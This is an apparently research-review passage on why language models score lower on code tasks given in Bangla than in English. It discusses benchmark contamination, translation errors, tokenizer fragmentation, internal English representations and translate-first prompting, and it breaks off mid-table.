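Models can carry memorised material from one language to another. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites research in which models recalled memorised English text when prompted in other languages, including some with little data. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that training models on translated benchmarks raised their scores on the English version of the MMLU exam by 5 to 10 percent. European languages had a stronger effect than Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Neither result concerns code, but they make it unsafe to assume that a new Bangla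 translation of a benchmark is free of contamination.

### Copies of HumanEval and MBPP in training data

HumanEval's hand-written tasks have spread widely since OpenAI released them. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), Matton, Sherborne and colleagues found every HumanEval prompt at least 43 times in public GitHub repositories. They also gave a commercial model some of the prompts with part of the instructions missing, and it still returned the exact reference solution. *The Stack* (2022), a paper on a large collection of open-source code, reports exact copies of HumanEval prompts in every Python training set its team built from that collection.

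Many MBPP tasks may have been online before the benchmark existed, because the crowdworkers who wrote them could consult websites. *MHPP* (2024) reports that a leakage detector flagged 65.4 percent of MBPP's test tasks, and that many of them were found on programming tutorial sites such as GeeksforGeeks.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, measured how much benchmark exposure matters. They searched the training data of StarCoderBase, an open code model, for programs that matched the reference solutions in text or structure. They found matches for 18.9 percent of HumanEval tasks and 20.8 percent of MBPP test tasks. The scores they report imply that the model solved 20 of the 31 HumanEval tasks with a match, but only 30 of the other 133. On MBPP, it solved about 71 percent of the tasks with a match and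 34 percent of the rest.

Models trained on another collection, which had far fewer of these solutions, generally did worse on the matched MBPP tasks than on the rest, so the matched tasks were probably not just easier. But a match does not prove that the benchmark itself leaked. One MBPP solution checks a list for repeated numbers by comparing the list's length with that of the corresponding set, and it matched an unrelated function that does the same with a graph.

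Without the matched tasks, StarCoderBase's score fell by about 8 points on each benchmark. If the model could recall those solutions only from English prompts, memorization would widen its language gap by roughly that much. That is less than the 23 points GPT-3.5 loses in Bangla on mHumanEval, but more than the 5 points Gemma 3 loses. The estimate covers only exact matches in one older model, and Riddell and colleagues did not test prompts in other languages.

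Synthetic training data can have a similar effect. WizardCoder was trained on evol-instruct, a set of generated exercises, and Matton and colleagues found that many of these were equivalent to HumanEval tasks. When they added the set to another model's training data, that model's HumanEval score rose by 9 percent, but its score on newly written tasks did not change. WizardCoder scores 71 points lower in Bangla than in English on mHumanEval, so a boost of this size to its English score would explain only a small part of the gap.

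### Tests that separate memory from comprehension

Newly written tasks are the most direct check for benchmark exposure. Matton and colleagues had programmers write 161 Python problems that were not easy to find online. GPT-3.5 solved 75 percent of HumanEval but 37 percent of the new problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88 and 64 percent. These drops reflect difficulty as well as any contamination, because the programmers had to write problems that a strong model could not solve. To see whether memorization affects the language gap, researchers need old and new tasks of similar difficulty, each in English and Bangla. If the gap is 20 points on the old tasks and 12 on the new ones, memorization of the English text may explain the 8-point difference.

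Renaming functions tests whether the name triggers recall. For example, a researcher could rename `how_many_times`, the HumanEval function that counts overlapping substrings, to `count_occurrences` in both the English and non-English prompts. The new name is just as informative, so a drop in the score would suggest that the old one had triggered recall. Replacing it with `f` would also remove the clue to what the function does. No published comparison of prompt languages appears to have tried either change. Paraphrasing the English description can reveal whether the model has memorised its wording, although paraphrases can also lower scores for other reasons.

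A third check is to change what the program has to do. For `how_many_times`, the altered description could say that overlapping occurrences do not count:

```python
assert how_many_times('aaaa', 'aa') == 3   # original task
assert how_many_times('aaaa', 'aa') == 2   # altered task
```

Testers must also remove the sample outputs, since they would reveal the change. A model that still returns 3 may be repeating the published solution. If it returns 3 more often in Bangla than in English, it probably recognised the task without fully understanding the Bangla description, and its answer would have passed on the original task.

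Contamination can also matter less than simpler faults. Peter and colleagues note that memorised English problems could have widened the gaps on MGSM, the translated mathematics test. But when they corrected the translations and the answer extraction, GPT-5's gap in Bangla nearly closed, so memorisation can explain little of it.

### Languages that a contest site supports

AtCoder publishes its problems in Japanese and English, and LeetCode in English and Chinese. Tokumasu and colleagues found that models tended to do better in a site's official languages. The advantage is clear on LeetCode, where Chinese was best or tied for best in 11 of 18 comparisons, each covering one model at one difficulty level, and Japanese in only two. It is weaker on AtCoder, where English was best or tied in 12 of 22 Python comparisons, Japanese in eight and Chinese in four, excluding ties at zero.

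The study cannot show whether this advantage comes from exposure during training or from clearer official texts, because every problem in an unsupported language is a translation from English. Tokumasu and colleagues argue that new translations avoid contamination because no model has seen them. But this may make the comparison less fair, because the model could remember the official version and not the translated one. They later acknowledge that exposure could explain some of the differences.

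The C++ results give some evidence against exposure as the main reason. C++ is widely used in programming contests, so familiarity with Japanese solutions should help there too. But Chinese, which AtCoder does not support, was best or tied for best in seven C++ comparisons, the same number as Japanese.

Researchers could test this better with new contest problems, by comparing the gap on problems of the same difficulty published before and after a model's training data ends. AtCoder holds a contest almost every week, with official texts in both Japanese and English. However, Afrin and colleagues avoided contest problems partly because a Japanese contest might favour Japanese prompts.

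### Ceilings and floors

When a model solves nearly every task in English, it has few tasks left to distinguish one language from another. This is a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when the model solves almost nothing in English, so its score has little room to fall. Suppose that switching to another language always halves the odds of solving a task. The gap in points then depends on the English score:

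| English score | Score in the other language | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 96.1 | 1.9 |
| 90 | 81.8 | 8.2 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On HumanEval, a gap of 1.9 points is three tasks, too few to distinguish from chance. Small translation errors also matter more when scores are near the ceiling. If errors make 2 percent of the translated tasks impossible, a perfect model will appear to have a 2-point gap.

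The Python results for AtCoder show both effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the best and worst language shrank from 15.9 points on the easiest problems to 1.6 on the hardest, where it solved almost nothing. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference grew from 1.0 to 5.3 points as the problems became harder. For GPT-4o, the difference was 1.6 points on both the easiest and hardest problems, although its scores fell from about 93 to 47 percent, so its high scores on the easy problems were probably not hiding a large gap.

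*BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides harder tasks for Bangla. It includes HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and 713 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, all translated into 16 languages and corrected by native speakers. Averaged over these languages and English, DeepSeek-V3 solved 83.2 percent of HumanEval+ and 60.4 percent of LiveCodeBench, while the small model Aya Expanse 8B solved 33.8 and 7.8 percent. LiveCodeBench is therefore better for detecting a gap in DeepSeek-V3, but Aya's score on it is so close to zero that there is little room for a gap to appear.

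Researchers should set the difficulty using results from other models, because keeping only the tasks that the tested model happened to solve in English would favour English.

Huang and colleagues also define the gap in a way that hides languages that score higher than English. They subtract each language's score from the English score, replace negative differences with zero and take the average. If English scores 60 and four other languages score 64, 62, 58 and 56, the ordinary average gap is zero, but their formula gives 1.5 points.

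### Denser tests

Benchmarks with more tests can also reveal a gap that smaller test sets miss. In the versions used by Boussaha and colleagues, HumanEval+ raises the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 748, and MBPP+ raises it from 3 to 105. HumanEval-XL averages 8.33 tests per task, according to Peng and colleagues.

More tests lower the scores but do not always widen the gap. Let E and B be the original English and Bangla scores, and let w be the share of previously accepted programs that fail the new tests in each language. The new gap is

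E · (1 − w_English) − B · (1 − w_Bangla)

If the new tests reject 10 percent of the accepted programs in both languages, an English score of 90 becomes 81 and a Bangla score of 80 becomes 72, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9. The gap grows only if the new tests reject enough additional Bangla programs. This could happen if a model often misses a condition in the Bangla text that the original tests don't check.

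Boussaha and colleagues ran both versions in English and Arabic. The table shows the gap in points for five of their models.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.3 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Llama's gap doubled on both benchmarks, but on HumanEval that was an increase of only four tasks. Qwen3 235B's gap disappeared on HumanEval+ because the extra tests rejected 14 of its English programs and only six of its Arabic ones. Gemma 3 27B's much larger apparent change, from 1.2 to 8.7 points, depends on an Arabic HumanEval+ score of 69.3 percent. That score must be a mistake, because the nearest possible scores with 164 tasks are 68.9 and 69.5 percent.

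Denser tests are still worth using because they make scores more accurate in every language. But researchers usually need harder tasks as well to reveal a gap hidden by a score ceiling.

### Tasks first written in Bangla

Translated benchmarks contain tasks that English-speaking programmers thought of, and they may not resemble what Bangla speakers ask. For example, a shop owner in Dhaka might want a function that formats prices in the South Asian way, with a comma before the last three digits and then after every two:

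```python
assert format_taka(1234567) == "12,34,567"
```

If a Bangla prompt calls for South Asian digit grouping, `12,34,567`, and a model uses Python's standard formatting, `1,234,567`, the model may understand Bangla well but not know the convention. The task therefore also needs an English version. If the model fails both versions, the prompt language is probably not the cause.

A search found no coding benchmark first written in Bangla. In mathematics, *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) offers an example to follow in building one. Its Korean benchmark combines questions translated from English into Korean with others translated from Korean into English. GPT-4o translated the questions and people reviewed the translations. The team also searched a large Korean web collection for the Korean questions, because having seen them in training could raise a model's Korean scores, just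 as exposure to English questions raises its English scores.

A Bangla benchmark built this way could separate the effect of language from the advantage of the original text. Suppose the English score is 18 points higher than the Bangla score on tasks first written in English, but only 6 points higher on tasks first written in Bangla. If the two sets are equally hard and the original text gives the same advantage in both languages, the language effect is the average, 12 points, because the original text widens the gap by 6 points in the first set and narrows it by 6 in the second.

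### Confounds and how to check for them

The table lists the confounds covered so far, including those from translating the tasks, running the models and scoring the programs.

| Confound | Effect on the gap | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation errors | Usually inflate it | Strong models fail the same translated tasks | Ask native-speaking programmers to solve the tasks from the translation |
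| Translation clearer than the original | Hides it | Several models do better with the translation | Repair the English text first |
| Awkward wording | Inflates it | Scores also fall on an English back-translation | Compare both English versions |
| Removal of tasks that are hard to translate | Hides it | The benchmark has fewer tasks than its source | Correct the translations and keep every task |
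| English names and visible tests | Hide it | The model solves tasks without the description | Use neutral names and hide the tests |
| Different prompts, settings or model versions | Either | Records differ between languages | Run all languages together under the same conditions |
| Output limit | Usually inflates it | More replies reach the limit in one language | Raise the limit for every language |
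| Failed code extraction | Either | Programs are unusually short or lack imports | Keep the raw replies and repeat the extraction |
| Extra attempts or tools in one language | Usually favour that language | Workflows differ | Give every language the same help |
| Chance | Either | The confidence interval includes zero | Compare task by task and use more tasks |
| Repeated runs counted as separate tasks | Make a small gap look certain | The test uses more pairs than there are tasks | Average the runs of each task |
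| Gap measure that cannot be negative | Inflates it | Shuffled language labels also produce a gap | Report signed differences from English |
| Memory of the English description | Inflates it | The English advantage shrinks on new tasks | Use new tasks of equal difficulty |
| Memory of the function name | Hides it | The model solves the old task after the description changes | Rename functions and alter requirements |
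| Official text in only some languages | Favours those languages | The best language changes with the platform | Use new problems with official text in both languages |
| Ceiling | Hides it | Both scores are close to 100 percent | Use harder tasks |
| Floor | Hides it | Both scores are close to zero | Use easier tasks |
| Weak tests | Can hide it | Added tests reject more programs in one language | Use HumanEval+, MBPP+ or similar tests |
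| Tasks all first written in English | Can inflate it | The gap changes with the original language of the task | Include tasks first written in each language |

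## Why a model that can code fails on the same task in another language

Some gaps are too large for these confounds to explain. Phi-4, for example, could write most of the programs in the BLP-2025 competition, but not when it was given the tasks in Bangla.

A model can misread the task, plan a solution that doesn't work, or plan well but write invalid code. The wrong program often shows which of these happened, but the reason is harder to find. Researchers have looked mainly at the amount of training data, tokenizers that break the text into small pieces, and signs that models process other languages partly through English.

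### What the wrong programs show

Aya's program for finding the largest number in a list, written from a prompt in Rundi, fails only because the code is invalid. Besides `kuri` and `subiza` for `for` and `return`, it has `namba` for `if` and `hagati` for `in`. With these four keywords restored and the names put into English, the program is correct:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    if not numbers:
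        return None
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

(The original also reuses the list's name for the loop variable, which Python allows.) Aya evidently parsed the request correctly and produced a working method. GPT-3.5's leap-year program in Nyanja is a mixed case, because even with `print` restored it would give the wrong answer for the year 2000.

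GPT-4o answered the mistranslated Zulu prompt about prime numbers with valid Python for the wrong task. The program collects the digits of a number, so 123.456 becomes 123456. It is a good example of a misread task, but weak evidence that GPT-4o reads Zulu badly, because the prompt might have confused a Zulu speaker too.

When prompted in Sinhala to reverse a list, WizardCoder wrote a C program that doesn't contain a list. The model may not have understood the prompt, but the program has so little to do with the request that it is impossible to tell.

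In *mHumanEval*, Raihan and colleagues report that code from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had almost no compilation problems, and that many of the failed programs were written for the wrong task. Aya often mixed in words from other languages, while DeepSeek-Coder and WizardCoder sometimes produced nonsense. Stronger models therefore seem to fail mostly because they misread the task, while weaker models also have trouble writing the code.

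But the paper gives no counts, and it doesn't sort the failures from English prompts in the same way. A strong model's failed programs from English prompts are probably valid Python too, so some of this pattern may have nothing to do with the prompt language. Researchers could measure the share of reading errors by taking the tasks that a model solves only in English and asking it to restate the non-English version in English before it writes any code. A wrong restatement would point to a reading error, while a correct one followed by a wrong program would point to an error at a later stage.

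### Failures on story-like problems

Tokumasu and colleagues suspected that models misread problems told as stories. They called a problem narrative if it had a concrete subject such as a named person, expressed its goal in terms of the story, or contained sentences that a solver doesn't need. By this definition, 37 of 50 hard AtCoder problems and 16 of 32 hard LeetCode problems were narrative. (The paper's introduction gives a lower share for LeetCode, 21.2 percent.)

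One of the AtCoder problems is about a round cake cut into 16 slices. Two people want A and B slices, and neither may take two adjacent ones. They can do this whenever A and B are both at most 8, because one person can take every second slice and the other can choose from those in between. DeepSeek-V3.2 treated the leftover slices as if they belonged to a third person under the same rule. The two conditions are:

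```python
max(A, B, 16 - A - B) <= 8   # DeepSeek-V3.2
max(A, B) <= 8               # correct
```

If the two people want 3 and 4 slices, 9 are left over, and the program wrongly answers that it can't be done.

Two annotators reviewed 50 random DeepSeek failures on narrative AtCoder problems and attributed 20 to the narrative. Their chance-corrected agreement before discussing their labels was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Tokumasu and colleagues conclude that language bias comes mainly from misunderstanding and poor abstraction rather than from logic errors.

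The review shows that a strong model can misread a story, but not that it does so more often in one language than in another. The team did not compare failures between prompt languages, and the mistake about the cake could easily happen in English. DeepSeek-V3.2 also did about equally well on AtCoder in all three languages, so there was hardly any gap to explain. Even in a sample made up entirely of narrative problems, 30 of the 50 failures had causes other than misreading the story.

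A comparison of narrative and plain problems is inconclusive too. After machine translation, the closed models did worse on narrative than on plain AtCoder problems in four of six comparisons, but on LeetCode they did at least as well on narrative problems in all six. The team suggests that length explains the difference between the sites, since AtCoder problems have a median of 12 sentences and LeetCode problems have a median of 5. But only 13 of the AtCoder problems were plain, and they may have been easier. A better test would remove the story from each problem in every language. The gap between languages should then shrink if stories contribute to it.

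### How much Bangla the models have seen

PaLM's training text contained about 13,000 times as much English as Bangla. The imbalance is smaller in collections built for Indian languages. *Script Fragmentation and Format* puts the curated Bangla text in one of them, Sangraha, at roughly 30 billion tokens. *Structural Silence* (2026) uses a figure of about 2 trillion tokens for the English text in another collection, Common Corpus, which is about 67 times as much. The two collections are not directly comparable, and the difference in content is probably larger because the same content usually takes more tokens in Bangla than in English.

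For coding, training data that pairs Bangla instructions with working programs probably matters more than Bangla text in general. In *TigerCoder*, Raihan and colleagues argue that models have trouble turning Bangla instructions into programs because Bangla is rare in the training data and often appears without code. This is plausible, but they did not count the pairs of Bangla instructions and programs in any model's training data.

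One of the tested models, the 2-billion-parameter Titu-LLM, fits the explanation. It was trained further on 4.4 billion tokens of Bangla text but not on instructions. It solved 20 percent of mHumanEval in English and 2 percent in Bangla, so that much ordinary Bangla text was evidently not enough. But the model is weak in both languages and differs from the better ones in many other ways.

Most of the evidence for training data as a cause is correlational. Scores in mHumanEval fall from the high-resource classes to the low-resource ones, but translation quality falls too. The pattern also has exceptions. *Script Fragmentation and Format* compared ten open models in English and Bangla on tests of knowledge and reasoning, with another model judging the answers. Qwen2.5 7B, whose developers list Bangla among its training languages, had a gap of 24.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers don't,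 had a gap of 23.9. (Both figures leave out a mathematics test on which the scoring seems to have gone wrong.)

Model size also matters. On the full set of tests, the gap was 17 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 10 points for the 70-billion-parameter version, although the two presumably trained on much the same text. A larger model may need fewer Bangla examples because it can make better use of what it has learned in English.

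Fine-tuning a model on Bangla code data is a stronger test of whether missing data causes the gap, because it changes the training data directly, but it needs a control. Researchers could train one copy of a model on programs paired with Bangla instructions and another on the same programs paired with English instructions. If the gap shrank equally in both, the lack of Bangla instructions paired with code would not be the cause.

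### How tokenizers split Bangla

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. A program then finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, adds it to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Words common in the sample end up as single tokens.

An English letter takes one byte, but a Bangla letter or vowel sign takes three. Bangla words therefore need more merges, and they get fewer of them if the sample is mostly English. Consider this instruction in both languages:

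- Return the largest number
- বৃহত্তম সংখ্যাটি ফেরত দিন

Each version has four words, but the English one takes 25 bytes and the Bangla one 69. The last Bangla word, দিন, consists of two letters and a vowel sign. The number of tokens it needs depends on which merges are in the vocabulary:

| Merges in the vocabulary | How দিন is split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | E0, A6, A6, E0, A6, BF, E0, A6, A8 | 9 |
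| The common byte pair E0 A6 | E0A6, A6, E0A6, BF, E0A6, A8 | 6 |
| Every letter and sign | দ, ি, ন | 3 |
| The whole word | দিন | 1 |

Measured averages cover much of this range. *Script Fragmentation and Format* reports that a Bangla word takes an average of 7.9 tokens with the Llama 3 tokenizer and 4.0 with Tekken, a tokenizer from the French company Mistral. With three of the four tokenizers in that study, the average Bangla token covered less than one letter. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an Indian model whose developers added entries for Indian languages to an existing tokenizer, which cut the Bangla average from 3.06 to 2.14 tokens per word. The last column of the next table applies these averages to a four-word sentence like the one above.

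| Tokenizer | Tokens per word | Four-word sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Bangla | 7.9 | 32 |
| Tekken, Bangla | 4.0 | 16 |
| Indian model, before the extension | 3.1 | 12 |
| Indian model, after the extension | 2.1 | 9 |
| English, typical | 1.3 | 5 |

(The two studies used different texts, so small differences between their figures mean little.)

Newer tokenizers often need far fewer tokens for non-English text. According to *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), a Nepali word takes 6.98 tokens on average with the GPT-4 tokenizer and 2.32 with GPT-4o's, while an English word takes about 1.2 with either. But a tokenizer that suits one Indian language can work badly for another. Tekken is the best of the four tested on Bangla, but it has no tokens for the script of Odia, a language of eastern India. In an example from *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026), a 37-character Odia sentence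 takes 99 tokens with Tekken and 21 with a tokenizer adapted to Indian scripts.

In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) found that three recent tokenizers were almost equally efficient on programming languages but differed widely on human languages. The extra tokens are therefore mostly in the task description and in any explanation or comments the model writes in Bangla, rather than in the program itself.

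### Whether the extra tokens cause the failures

More tokens make a prompt slower and more expensive to process and can push a reply over an output limit, but it is less clear that they make a model misunderstand the prompt. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, the correlation between tokens per word and test scores was only −0.23, and the ten models shared four tokenizers. Mistral Small, which uses the Tekken tokenizer, needed about half as many tokens for Bangla as Llama 3.3 70B. Its gap was still slightly larger (12.5 points versus 10.0), though it is also a much smaller model.

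Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) provide better evidence in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 54 different tokenizers, keeping the design, training data and number of training tokens the same. They then measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of text using its predictions, where fewer bits mean better predictions.

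The choice of tokenizer made a measurable difference in all 31 languages. Bangla was the second most sensitive, after Chinese. Leaving a language out of the text used to build the tokenizer made predictions in that language worse.

However, giving languages with little data a larger share of that text did not help. In one version, Tamil got the largest share, and the model's predictions worsened more for Tamil than for any other language. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what the additional tokens meant, in which case a better tokenizer can't make up for missing training data.

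The number of tokens may also matter mainly because it determines how much text a model sees in training. If the number of training tokens is fixed, a model whose tokenizer splits Bangla into many small tokens trains on less Bangla text. When the team adjusted for the amount of text, the link between compact tokenization and better predictions was significant in only one of four versions of the analysis.

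This experiment shows that tokenizers affect how well a model predicts Bangla text. *Beyond Text Compression* (2025) also trained models that differed only in their tokenizers, and found that the choice of tokenizer mattered more in multilingual settings than in English. But neither study tested coding. Researchers could do so by training two models on the same text, one with a tokenizer that keeps common Bangla words whole, and comparing their coding gaps. If the gaps were equal, splitting words would not be an important cause.

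### English in the middle layers

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces an updated vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step to the vector h from an earlier layer:

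p = softmax(W · h)

The most probable token shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. (In practice, researchers first rescale the vector as the model does at the end.)

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the logit lens on four open models writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water" and "lake" appeared in the middle layers before the model produced *eau* and *lac*. Grammatical words such as *du* did not show this pattern. In Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first was 71 percent for Gemma 2 27B, 69 percent for Mixtral 8x22B, 55 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and 41 percent for Aya 23 35B, which was trained on the most languages of the four.

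The team also changed the models' internal vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "hate" from the vector for "love" gives a direction, and adding that direction to the model's vectors while it writes makes the text more about love. Such directions worked best when the team computed them from English, even if the model was writing in another language.

This intervention shows that English-based directions can influence what a model writes in other languages. Schut and colleagues also state that English-centred processing makes models perform worse in those languages, but they did not compare task scores with and without such processing, or study Bangla or code.

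### Disputes about internal English

Later work questions how much of this English is in the model and how much comes from the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined the same internal vectors in three ways:

- the logit lens;
- the tuned lens, which first adjusts each layer's vector to resemble those of the last layer;
- a statistical model that compares the vector with typical vectors for each language, without turning it into words.

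The logit lens detected far more English than the tuned lens or the statistical model. For Llama 3.1, it showed strong signs of English on exam questions in other languages, while the statistical model placed the same vectors closer to the languages of the questions. None of these methods is neutral. The logit lens applies a matrix meant for the last layer to vectors from earlier layers, and the tuned lens may favour the language of the final output.

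Even where English words do appear, the model may not be translating the prompt. It may instead store concepts in a form shared by all languages but shaped mostly by English, a possibility described in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026). A result in *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) fits this view. When Llama 3 translated the German for "red apple" into French, the middle layers favoured the English word "apple" where English would have "red". French puts the noun first here, so the English word was already in the French position.

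The same study found no English in the middle layers of mGPT, a small model whose training text had no dominant language, so not all multilingual models work this way. By contrast, *Separating Syntax from Language* reports that *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that the shared forms depend little on the mix of training languages.

Only one of these studies included a coding benchmark. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens at the start of the models' reasoning, on a set of tasks that included 50 from HumanEval. Qwen3 shifted to English in earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese did. The paper presents this result as suggestive and does not show that the shift affects whether the programs are correct.

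Working internally in English might even help a model write code. Models have learned most of what they know about programming from English text, and they can draw on that knowledge when a Bangla request activates the same concepts. The harm would come from losing details, such as a condition in the Bangla text, when the model converts the request into the representation its languages share.

Activation patching, the main method in *Separating Syntax from Language*, could test this. It replaces a vector in one run of a model with the vector from another run. If a model solves a task in English but not in Bangla, researchers could copy the middle-layer vectors from the English run into the Bangla run. If the model then wrote a correct program, the loss must have occurred in the earlier layers, while the model was reading the prompt. If it still failed, the problem would probably be in a later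 stage. Researchers could also compare models that differ in how much English they use internally but are otherwise similar. If the coding gap were the same in these models, internal English would be an unlikely cause.

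## Whether translating the prompt or training on the language closes the gap

Translating a Bangla task into English should help if the model fails because it can't interpret the Bangla, and training it on Bangla instructions paired with code should help if it fails because it was trained on too few such pairs. Testing these remedies therefore provides evidence about the cause as well as practical advice.

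### Three versions of each task

A full test of translation compares scores on three versions of the same tasks: the original English (E), the Bangla text (B, direct prompting), and the Bangla text machine-translated into English (T, translate-first prompting).

| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| E − B | The cross-lingual gap |
| T − B | What a Bangla speaker gains by translating first |
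| E − T | What disappears on the way from English to Bangla and back |

Suppose a model scores 80 on the original English prompts, 55 on the Bangla versions, and 75 when the Bangla versions are machine-translated into English. Translation recovers 20 of the 25 points, so the model could write those programs but had trouble with the Bangla text. If the score after translation is still 55, the machine translation may have garbled the tasks, or the Bangla versions may already have lacked some of the information. To find out which, a bilingual programmer could correct the translations using only the Bangla text. If the score stays at 55, the problem is in the Bangla text.

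These benchmarks probably overstate how much translation helps. Their tasks were first written in English, so the translator only has to translate them back, and a model that had MBPP in its training data may reproduce the original statement. Requests that Bangla speakers write themselves could be harder to translate.

### The translation test in TigerCoder

Raihan and colleagues measured all three scores for 13 models on two benchmarks, using Meta's NLLB to translate the Bangla prompts. The table shows pass@1 on mHumanEval, in percent, for five of the models.

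| Model | English | Bangla | Bangla translated by NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79 | 56 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74 | 56 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69 | 64 | 59 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 73 | 15 | 10 |
| Phi-4 | 79 | 10 | 4 |

Translation lowered pass@1 in 24 of the 26 comparisons. Raihan and colleagues concluded that translation does not help with code, and explained that NLLB often replaced technical words with words that mean something else. They give a few examples but do not count how often this happened.

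Technical words lost in translation cannot explain Phi-4's score. Gemma 3 solved 59 percent of the tasks from the same English translations, so most of the translations must have been usable, and Phi-4 normally does better than Gemma 3 in English. In all 26 comparisons, the score after translation is within 12 points of the model's Bangla score, however high its English score is. It looks as if some models never received the English text or something else went wrong in these runs.

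The pass@k values are also suspect. With translated prompts, GPT-4o-mini scores 45 percent on mHumanEval with one program, 59 percent with ten and 49 percent with a hundred. The score can't fall as programs are added if all the values come from the same set of programs, but it does in 15 of the 26 rows for translated prompts and in none of the 26 for Bangla prompts. Separate sets could produce small drops, but TigerLLM 9B falls from 74 percent with ten programs to 60 percent with a hundred. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against translation.

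### Translation in the BLP-2025 competition

Three teams in the competition on Bangla code generation compared Bangla prompts with translated ones on the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Asib and colleagues had the model translate the prompts itself. Rahman, Shochcho and Fahim (2025), in *AlphaBorno at BLP-2025 Task 2*, used GPT-4o as the translator. Dewan and Rifat (2025), in *PyBhasha at BLP-2025 Task 2*, tried NLLB and GPT-4.1.

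| Team | Translator | Bangla | Translated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asib and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 74 | 81 | 7 |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 40.4 | 46.4 | 6.0 |
| Dewan and Rifat | NLLB | 67.2 | 68.2 | 1.0 |
| Dewan and Rifat | GPT-4.1 | 67.2 | 76.0 | 8.8 |

The teams gave the model different amounts of help, such as solved examples and tests, so only their gains can be compared. All three saw an improvement, but the one with NLLB was very small.

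Dewan and Rifat found much the same with four other open models. On the competition's final tasks, translating the prompts into English with GPT-4.1 raised the five models' scores by 5 to 9 points, while translating them with NLLB changed the scores by between −1.8 and +4.6 points. NLLB turned a request for the lateral surface area of a cone into one for "a cornered side area". In another task, which was to sum the XOR of all pairs of numbers, it left out the XOR operation and the pairs, so a model that followed the translation exactly would solve the wrong problem.

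These results support part of the explanation in *TigerCoder*, since NLLB does lose technical meaning, but they don't support its scores. Llama 3.1 8B solved 47 percent of the final tasks from NLLB's English translations, whereas *TigerCoder* lists 19 percent on MBPP for the closely related Llama 3.2 11B.

GPT-4.1's advantage may not be entirely due to better translation. Dewan and Rifat describe its output as rewritten instructions, and a strong model may clarify a vague statement as it translates. That clarification would help English speakers too. To separate the two effects, someone would also have to measure the gain from having GPT-4.1 rewrite the original English statements.

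The clearest evidence about the cause comes from tests by Asib and colleagues, in which Phi-4 rose from 20 to 74 percent. This means that most of its failures came from misreading the Bangla. The other five models gained 5 to 9 points.

### Mistakes that were already in the Bangla prompts

Translation cannot restore information that the Bangla prompt lacks. Asib and colleagues describe a task that should ask whether the roots of a quadratic equation are reciprocals of each other. In the English translation, the roots are "in competition with each other". The error is already in the Bangla prompt, although the team blames the translation step. The prompt uses প্রতিদ্বন্দ্বিতা, which means competition, and calls the equation চতুর্ভুজ, the word for a four-sided figure.

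Another of their examples asks for the এমনকি numbers from a mixed list. This word means "even" as in "even so", while the Bangla word for an even number is জোড়. The translator dropped এমনকি, so the English version asks for all the numbers in the list.

These mistakes are typical of machine translation. *BanglaForge* describes the competition's dataset as machine-translated, although nearly all of it seems to come from MBPP-Bangla, which Raihan and colleagues say was translated by humans. Whatever their origin, these mistakes inflate the measured gap, because a Bangla-speaking programmer would misread the prompts too.

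A translator with access to a task's tests can sometimes repair an instruction that is missing a word. If a test expects `[2, 4]` from a list containing 1, 2 and 4, the missing word is probably "even". Asib and colleagues report that they gave their translator all of a task's tests, but the prompt they published contains only the instruction.

### Separating translation from tests and repair

Many teams combined translation with other help, which makes the effect of translation look larger. *Code_Gen at BLP-2025 Task 2* (Agarwala, Islam and Ghosh, 2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 60.7 percent of the tasks without translation and 83.8 percent with translation and visible tests. It states that translation alone was not enough to improve the results, but gives no separate score for it. In the study by Jalil and colleagues, a single visible test added about 25 points for GPT-OSS 120B, and Google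 Translate added almost nothing. The tests could therefore account for GPT-5's whole gain of 23 points.

Rahman and colleagues added the steps one at a time. They first translated the prompts, then included the task's visible test and further tests that GPT-4o had written, and finally let the model repair a failing program up to three times.

| Model | Translation only | With tests | With tests and repair |
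|---|---|---|---|
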